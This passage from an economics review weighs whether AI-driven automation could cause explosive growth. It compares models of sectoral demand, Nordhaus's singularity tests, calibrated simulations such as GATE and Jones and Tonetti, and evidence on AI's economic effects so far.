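| Other services | +4.1 | +0.9 | +1.2 |

In Foerster and colleagues' model, 2.7 percent of GDP shifts from goods to services. They do not forecast aggregate growth, but if productivity grew 2 percentage points a year faster in goods than in services, this shift would lower annual growth by only about 0.05 percentage points.

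The two methods' results differ most for intellectual property products, the sector that includes software, and both methods rely on data that end in 2018. The model also fixes the combined share of durable goods, construction and intellectual property products at about a tenth of consumption, according to the technical appendix by Foerster and colleagues. Households in the model therefore can't start spending a large part of their budgets on AI.

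### Cheaper equipment can change which sectors are slow

All these projections assume that each sector keeps roughly its own pace of progress. In *Capital Embodied Structural Change*, Caunedo and Keller (2023) attribute part of that pace to the equipment a sector buys. Between 1948 and 2020, the price of new equipment and software relative to consumption fell by 1.5 percent a year in agriculture, about 3 percent in manufacturing and more than 4 percent in services. (Their draft gives two slightly different sets of figures for manufacturing and services.) The price fell most in services because they buy more of the equipment whose price falls fastest.

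Yet services became more expensive relative to manufactures. Cheaper equipment lowers a sector's prices only to the extent that it relies on capital, and manufacturing became much more capital-intensive after 1980. Farming already relied heavily on capital in 1948, so even a slow fall in equipment prices had a large effect on farm prices.

Caunedo and Keller run their model with cheaper capital as the only source of progress to isolate its effect on employment. In that run, cheaper capital accounts for all of the movement of workers out of agriculture that the full model generates, and 27 percent of the movement into services. Its role in services has grown since the 1990s.

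Current differences in productivity growth could eventually reverse as services use more capital. AI might speed this up, since offices and hospitals can buy it as easily as factories can. A forecaster who assumes that today's slow sectors will stay slow could then overestimate the cost disease. But the reversal would not extend to services that customers want only a person to provide.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

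In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, a draft of an article published in 2021, Nordhaus (2017) asked whether spending was moving toward the products that improve fastest. If it were, this shift in demand alone would accelerate growth, an effect Nordhaus calls "growth euphoria" in contrast to the cost disease. Aggregate growth could then at most approach the growth rate of the fastest sector. For growth to accelerate without limit, machines would have to replace other inputs in production.

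Nordhaus uses data on US consumer spending in 89 categories from 1929 to 2012 to regress the change in each category's spending on the change in its price. The coefficients are generally positive, so categories whose relative prices fell tended to take a smaller share of spending. These shifts lowered growth in total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

This does not establish that σ_C is below 1, because the test assumes that income elasticities are unrelated to price trends, but many services are luxuries whose relative prices rose. The past loss of growth is the same whether prices or incomes moved the shares, but the distinction matters a lot for a forecast in which both change much faster.

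An average over 89 categories could also miss the start of explosive growth because, as Nordhaus points out, a single category with rapidly falling prices would be enough to cause it if that category took over the whole budget. Six categories of information technology, including telephones and internet services, increased their combined share of the budget while their prices fell, but Nordhaus finds no consistent sign of elastic demand within that group.

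Nordhaus also proposes six tests on the production side. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker, *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), updates three of them and adds indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Ambiguous | Not included |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
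| Rising capital share of income | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative | Not included |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity growth hidden by mismeasurement | Negative | Not included |

Nordhaus defines the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, somewhat below the usual threshold for explosive growth. Extending the two positive trends in a straight line puts the singularity about a century away or more, but an explosion would not follow a straight line. In Nordhaus's simulation with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between capital and labor, the economy takes about 70 years to reach extreme growth and then accelerates very quickly.

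The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds no decisive evidence of transformation in its 12 indicators. Two show strong evidence, four show mild evidence, and six show no clear evidence either way. The strong rating for capital's share calls for caution, because the method counts the continuation of an old upward trend as evidence. The lab also tracks how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to capital along the whole supply chain. That share is flat or slightly falling, whereas it would approach 100 percent if machines were building machines without human help.

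Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, is more optimistic about productivity. He estimates that US productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He adds that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

The tracker has no test of consumer demand. Even an updated version of Nordhaus's test would miss much current spending on AI, because most of that spending is business investment. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* puts capital expenditure by the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026.

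### Computing as a worked case

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, according to Nordhaus. The price consumers paid for information processing equipment fell much more slowly, by about 10 percent a year relative to other consumption in the decade after 2000, presumably because a computer also contains a screen, a case and many other parts.

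The product's share of consumption was about 2.0 percent in 2000. With an elasticity of 1.25, the share would have reached 2.6 percent after ten years, which Nordhaus says is almost exactly what happened. Its contribution to consumption growth therefore rose from 0.20 to 0.26 percentage points a year. Demand was elastic and prices fell quickly, but the product was too small a share of consumption to change aggregate growth much.

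At that pace, computers would need about 150 years to reach half of consumer spending. If the elasticity of 1.25 also applied to computation itself, whose price fell 53 percent a year, they would need only about 30 years. Computation has been getting cheaper for much more than 30 years, and computers still account for less than half of consumer spending, so demand for computation cannot have been that elastic the whole time.

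Businesses tell a less favorable story for growth.

Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of business income has fallen since the dot-com years. Nordhaus's estimates suggest that the elasticity of substitution between computing equipment and other capital may have dropped below 1 after 2000.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Software Eating the World* that producing and using software accounted for about half of US labor productivity growth. Software-producing industries make up only about 6 percent of the nonfarm economy but contributed more than 40 percent of the acceleration in TFP growth after 2017. Because these industries are so small, even 30 percent annual productivity growth in them would add less than 2 percentage points to aggregate growth until their share rose or other industries made good use of the software.

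Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking the price of AI capital together with its share of income to see whether AI and labor are substitutes. This is hard to do with national accounts because cloud subscriptions are often recorded as current costs instead of investment. A few leading AI companies also dominate the figures, and they may not resemble the firms that use their products.

Programming offers early evidence that a large gain in one task can shrink before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. The gap between code and releases concerns σ_T, since a release also requires design, testing and decisions about what to build. The gap between releases and downloads has more to do with demand, because users have limited time and may already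 have an app that does the job. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, however, because a company can benefit from software that it writes for its own staff and never releases.

### Why GDP and welfare diverge

Even correctly measured GDP does not tell us how much better off people are. Updating the weights on goods correctly captures the benefit when people buy more of something because its price fell, but Baqaee and Burstein showed that no single set of weights is right when people buy a different mix because they are richer.

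Suppose goods become 3 percent cheaper every year for 50 years, while money incomes and the price of services stay constant. Suppose also that goods fall from 60 to 40 percent of spending, entirely because real income rises. Chain-weighted growth then falls from 1.8 to 1.2 percent a year, averaging about 1.5 percent.

The rise in living standards can be measured by how much extra income people would have needed at the old prices to reach their new standard of living. A household at that standard spends only 40 percent of its budget on goods, so the price cuts were worth 1.2 percent a year to it. By this measure, its living standard rises about 1.8-fold over 50 years, while chain-weighted consumption rises 2.1-fold. Valuing both living standards at the new prices instead uses the poorer household's basket and gives growth of 1.8 percent a year.

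This could make the loss from structural change larger for welfare than for GDP. For a rough estimate, suppose the shift between industries that Duernecker and colleagues measured was steady and came entirely from income effects. TFP growth of 0.57 percent a year would then have been worth only about 0.33 percent a year at early postwar prices. If income effects caused half of the shift, the figure would be about 0.45 percent.

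Jaravel and Lashkari's correction of 0.18 percentage points a year also lowers estimated growth, but for a different reason. They value living standards at 2019 prices, and in their detailed data the prices of luxuries rose more slowly than those of necessities. Broad sectors show the opposite pattern, since services are luxuries and have become more expensive relative to goods. The direction of the correction therefore depends on the reference prices and on how finely one divides the products.

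Over the 64-year study period, the correction of 0.18 percentage points a year adds up to about 12 percent of consumption. It would be much larger if incomes rose a hundredfold and the prices of human-made and machine-made goods diverged widely.

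## Calibrated simulations and published forecasts

In Epoch AI's main simulation, world output grows 23 percent in 2027. In a simulation by Jones and Tonetti, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. The difference comes mostly from how fast machines take over tasks. None of it comes from changes in what people buy as they get richer, because both simulations assume that the economy makes a single final good.

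### Three simulations with one final good

Epoch AI's technical paper *GATE* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which investment pays for computing power and better algorithms, these let AI do more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. A planner sets investment to maximize a representative household's consumption over time. The default task elasticity σ_T is about 0.6. The paper acknowledges that its simple treatment of demand leaves out income effects.

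Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in this model can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. With full automation, much of the $50 trillion that the world's workers earn each year would go to AI, so labor's share of income would fall steeply.

Potlogea and Ho consider the 23 percent figure for 2027 extremely unlikely. They therefore tried three changes that slow the model down:

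- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never get past 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to other ones.

With all three in place, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around the point of full automation. But the model fits current investment badly. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, more than 60 times the capital spending of the five largest US technology firms that year. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap.

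Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on historical data. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown faster than people's, by 3.6 percentage points a year in US private business and 9.5 points a year in the computer industry. They set σ_T to 0.3 and run the model once with each figure.

With the private business figure, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its earlier trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

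Labor's share depends on what happens to those last tasks. It falls to zero if machines eventually do everything, stays at about 64 percent if the human tasks dwindle without ever disappearing, and rises toward 100 percent if people keep 3 percent of the tasks forever. With the private business figure, growth looks the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from GDP which case was coming. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines took over in the past, a method they describe as "heroic," and they call their numbers preliminary.

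Korinek and colleagues model three scenarios, which run only to 2030, and assign no probabilities to them. Their model, published by the Anthropic Institute, sets σ_T to 0.5 and assumes that AI can take over office and professional work but not physical work.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labor tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saving on each of those tasks | 26% | 36% | 55% |
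| GDP relative to an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, capital owners earn 81 percent more than they would in an economy without AI, and workers as a group earn 0.5 percent more. By the same comparison, pay is 11.5 percent lower in the exposed occupations and 34 percent higher in the others. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what they expect from AI, and the median answers imply an outcome close to the substantial scenario.

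Faster research contributes very little. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model can't produce a singularity, and they describe its research effects as a likely lower bound.

### When the elasticity matters

The elasticity σ_T hardly affects the extreme scenario for 2030. The following figures, which are not in the paper, come from solving the model's published equations with different elasticities and full employment. GDP is 42 percent above its path without AI when σ_T is 0.3, 43 percent when it is 0.5, and 48 percent when it is 0.9. Labor's share is between 44 and 45 percent in all three cases. The published GDP increase is smaller because unemployment reaches 12 percent in the paper's scenario.

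Spending doesn't shift much because AI makes these tasks only roughly half as expensive. Labor's share falls mainly because machine owners collect the payment for tasks that workers used to do. In the extreme scenario, machines take over tasks that had earned workers about 16 percent of national income, which is close to the whole fall in labor's share.

The elasticity becomes much more important once machines do nearly everything at almost no cost. If machines do 95 percent of tasks in unlimited amounts and all the workers move to the remaining 5 percent, output can rise at most 72-fold with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, and at most about 2,000-fold with GATE's 0.6.

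Jones and Tonetti's slow-growth result is also close to a threshold. They measure the strength of the feedback between ideas, automation and output with a number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and eventually settles down if it is below 1. Approximately,

Φ = (growth of human productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ_T)) / growth of output

For private business, they put the three growth rates at 0.5, 1.7 and 3 percent. With the elasticity σ_T at 0.3, Φ is just below 1. By this formula, an elasticity of 0.32 would be enough for an explosion, and the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use would raise Φ to 1.3. Charles Jones co-wrote both papers.

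The exact threshold isn't reliable, because fitting the model to a different elasticity would also change the estimated automation rate. Still, it isn't clear from the past which side of the threshold the economy is on. In the computer-industry version, the automation rate is 4 percent, so Φ is above 1 at any elasticity, but the explosion still takes decades.

### What an income effect would change

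None of these three teams ran a version with nonhomothetic demand, so the size and direction of the income effect must be inferred. One way to infer them is to treat GATE's tasks as finished goods and apply the output ceiling from the earlier two-good economy. The table keeps GATE's elasticity, and its last column treats human-made goods as luxuries, with an income parameter ε twice that of machine-made goods.

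| Share of goods that machines make | Highest possible output, homothetic demand | Highest possible output, human-made luxuries |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times the initial level | 2.3 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 11 times |
| 95% | 2,000 times | 150 times |

An income effect would therefore change little about GATE's prediction of 20 percent growth with 30 percent of tasks automated. It would matter much more later, but only if people insisted on human work for some goods. GATE allows machines to do every task, in which case spending could not shift to human-made luxuries.

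The first row also shows why the speed of automation matters in GATE. With 30 percent of tasks automated, output can rise 2.5-fold at most, which is enough for about five years of growth at 20 percent. Growth can continue at that rate only if AI keeps taking over new tasks.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people spent a larger share of their income on labor-intensive goods as they got richer, capital's share of income would fall and the feedback would weaken. In the version where human tasks dwindle but never disappear, private business growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, long after 2075, with capital's share at about 36 percent. If shifting demand held that share at 30 percent instead, the same equations would give long-run growth of only about 3 percent a year. To prevent an explosion in the computer-industry version, capital's share would have to settle near 20 percent. These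 calculations are rough because capital's share is an outcome of the model, not an input. But they suggest that a small change in what people buy could greatly affect growth when an economy is close to the threshold.

In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, income per person rises by a little under half between 2024 and 2030. Under Hubmer's formula and estimate of how strongly richer households favor labor-intensive goods, this growth would add roughly 1.5 to 4 percentage points to labor's share, depending on the elasticity. Labor's share would still fall by more than 10 points.

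The scenario puts teachers, doctors and performers in the group of workers that AI can replace, so its two groups don't separate human-made luxuries from other work, either. Korinek and colleagues assume AI will eventually be able to do all the work of the replaceable group. If many customers insisted on a human teacher or musician, AI would take over fewer tasks than they assume.

### Simulations with several sectors

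*Generative AI* (Liu 2024), a World Bank working paper, does include income effects, with demand for each of its four sectors responding differently to income. The sectors are agriculture, manufacturing, high-skill services such as finance and software, and low-skill services. Education and health care count as low-skill services because they are traded less and use less digital technology.

In Liu's most pessimistic scenario, AI makes productivity in high-skill services grow 50 percent faster and changes nothing else. Annual income growth rises by 0.046 percentage points at first, and the effect then fades. After a century, income is 2.4 percent higher, compared with 4.7 percent if the initial effect had lasted. Workers in high-skill services eventually become so productive that the sector needs fewer of them, and jobs move to low-skill services. Liu expects this shift to happen earlier,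 and at lower incomes, in developing countries.

The gain after a century is 19 percent if AI speeds up all four sectors, and 28 percent if it also creates products that permanently change what people want. In the second scenario, Liu changes both the income elasticities and the elasticity of substitution. The extra 9 percentage points therefore come from assuming that new products will shift demand in a helpful direction, and Imas and Trammell disagree about whether they will.

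Even 28 percent over a century is only a quarter of a percentage point a year. Liu assumes a modest improvement in productivity, so the result doesn't show that income effects rule out explosive growth. The model also can't show what happens to labor's share, because labor is the only input and always receives all income.

*Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026) simulates the Australian economy with 45 industries, 97 occupations and a household with homothetic CES preferences. After roughly two decades, AI has raised GDP by 29.8 percent and consumption by 16.2 percent. Consumption rises less because automated tasks need equipment, and a larger share of output has to go into building and replacing it. Averaged over 20 years, AI adds about 1.3 percentage points a year to GDP growth and about 0.75 points to consumption growth.

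Only a third of the GDP gain comes directly from doing tasks more productively. The rest comes from additional capital and from moving resources between uses. AI helps workers with 47 percent of the tasks they used to do alone and replaces them in 9 percent. Capital's share of income rises.

Lennox and Dixon find that the usual elasticities of substitution make little difference. It matters more whether AI brings very large gains to a few tasks. When they make such gains more common, the increase in GDP roughly doubles. An income effect would probably change little in their simulation, because consumption rises by only 16 percent.

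None of these models combines AI-automated research with demand that depends on income. Liu extends the model to endogenous growth, but the published simulations use the basic version. So nobody has used these models to test whether a shift toward human-made luxuries would slow the research feedback or only change what people consume while that feedback continues.

The next table shows how much each result depends on the three things that vary most between the models. The entries for income effects are inferences, except Liu's.

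| Result | Elasticity of substitution | Income effects | Speed of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE: growth above 20% with 30% of tasks automated | Moderate | Small | Large |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business: 2.5% growth by 2075 | Large | Small by 2075, potentially large later | Large |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry: infinite income before 2060 | Affects the date more than the outcome | Small, unless some goods need people | Large |
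| Korinek and colleagues: 15.4% growth and a 45% labor share in 2030 | Very small | 1.5 to 4 points of labor share | Large |
| Liu: income 2.4% to 28% higher after a century | Moderate, combined with income effects | Moderate, combined with the elasticity | Large |
| Lennox and Dixon: GDP 29.8% higher | Small | Small | No timing in the model, but the size of the gains matters |

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

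Several people in the AI industry expect growth of 10 percent a year or much more. The economist Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas think this is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline, though they say it isn't a forecast and the uncertainty is enormous. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving very quickly, but they question how much of this will show up in GDP.

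They recommend thinking about levels of income first. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce an explosion. They argue that it does so only under five conditions, all of which have to hold:

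- Automation spreads quickly through the entire economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever machines take over.
- Someone has the money to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

On the first condition, Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports Moll's view that automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has.

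The second condition, about the composition of demand, fails if consumers shift their spending to goods that still depend on people or on scarce physical inputs. Suppose automated goods make up 40 percent of spending and output of everything else grows 1 percent a year. For GDP to grow 10 percent a year, output of automated goods has to grow about 23 percent a year. If their share of spending falls to 20 percent, their output has to grow 46 percent a year.

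The five conditions don't all seem necessary for a short burst of growth. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from faster research. Research matters more for whether growth stays high after AI has taken over most of the tasks it can do. The conditions also aren't independent. AI that could automate research would probably also speed up automation in the rest of the economy, so multiplying five separate probabilities would understate the chance of explosive growth.

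Moll has also bet against explosive growth, staking $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll loses if US real GDP per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Andrew Ho has staked $200,000 on the same terms against a total of $50,000 from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At these odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, so someone could take MacAskill's side and still think Moll will probably win.

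MacAskill would win the bet under the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. The scenario's growth rate of 15.4 percent is a change in logarithms, equivalent to ordinary growth of about 16 percent per person. Because the bet uses official GDP, the outcome depends partly on what people buy. Moll could win even if the quantity of AI services grew explosively, provided their share of spending fell fast enough.

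Potlogea and Ho, by contrast, find it hard to see how anyone can be confident that explosive growth won't happen, because growth in their model accelerated sharply even when they included factors that slow it. They are equally critical of people who are nearly certain that it will happen.

The argument is a good reason not to dismiss the possibility of explosive growth, but the three obstacles to growth it considers don't include slow adoption by firms or a shift in demand toward human work. The model is also far off about current investment, which makes its predicted timing hard to trust.

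Another reply to Moll and Imas is that growth has accelerated before, as Tamay Besiroglu points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*. The world economy grows much faster today than it did before the Industrial Revolution, and early farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them. Some countries have also grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones.

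These cases show that growth can accelerate and can reach double digits. But catch-up growth is a poor guide to demand. A country like China could sell much of its growing factory output abroad, so its factories didn't depend only on demand from Chinese households, but the world as a whole has no one to export to. Workers in catch-up economies were also moving from farms to more productive jobs, whereas the cost disease moves them toward sectors with slow productivity growth.

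### Shrinking shares and missing customers

In December 2026 the economist Diane Coyle criticized the Anthropic Institute's scenarios for concentrating on what AI can produce. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, Coyle (2026) argues that growth comes from solving problems people still have, and that a technology stops driving growth once it has solved them. Electricity generation is now about 2 percent of British GDP and printing 0.5 percent, although a modern economy couldn't function without either. As AI gets cheaper, Coyle expects its share of GDP to fall in the same way and more of the economy's value to come from human relationships.

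A technology can add a lot to growth and still end up with a small share of spending. In the ten-year household example, machine-made goods ended up with 4 percent of spending, but GDP had risen almost sixfold by then. Coyle's argument is therefore stronger as a prediction about where growth will eventually come from than as a reason to rule out a decade of explosive growth.

Electricity and printing also replaced a fairly narrow range of work. AI could take over much of what managers, programmers and office workers do, and payments for that work make up a large part of GDP. AI's share of GDP might rise for years as it replaces these workers and fall only later, when competition has made its output cheap. In the extreme scenario, capital's share of income is still rising in 2030.

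Another concern is a shortage of total demand. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* works through an example in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and the owners of capital spend 20 cents. Prices fall 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so their basic level of consumption barely rises. When labor's share of income drops from 60 to 5 percent, output falls by almost half.

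The result depends heavily on that satiation. With these numbers, output falls if labor's share drops below 57 percent. If cheaper goods doubled basic consumption instead, output would fall only if labor's share dropped below about 6 percent. The example also leaves out investment. Imas includes it in a second version but assumes that interest rates can't fall far enough to make firms use all the savings, and output falls even further.

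Limits on demand can also slow growth without causing a collapse. In a semi-endogenous growth model with such limits, AI reduces total demand and slows GDP growth if it easily replaces workers. If AI can't easily replace them, growth may still slow because AI adds little to what the economy can produce.

Imas thinks negative growth is unlikely because labor's share would probably fall gradually, owners would find new things to buy or invest in, and governments would probably step in before the economy shrank. One option is a public fund that gives everyone a share of capital income. It would address a shortage of demand, but not the limit that the composition of demand puts on growth.

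### AI's effects so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find little sign of either an explosion or a collapse. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026 and report a surge of investment in data centers and rapid growth in the use of AI, although most firms still use it lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs are small and mixed, with some evidence of an impact on early-career workers.

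AI's effect on productivity has also been small so far. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the increase to causes that predate generative AI. The strong 2025 productivity figure reported by Brynjolfsson is therefore weak evidence of an AI boom. Carollo and colleagues still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

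AI has so far pushed some prices up. Data centers have made memory chips more expensive, and software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. Together these increases have raised headline inflation. The price effects in the models start when machine-made goods become cheaper for consumers, so the current investment boom is weak evidence of how people will spend their money if that happens.

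Korinek and colleagues point out that small effects would be expected either if AI never changes the economy much or if a major change has only just begun. In their simulations, almost all the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios appears after 2027.
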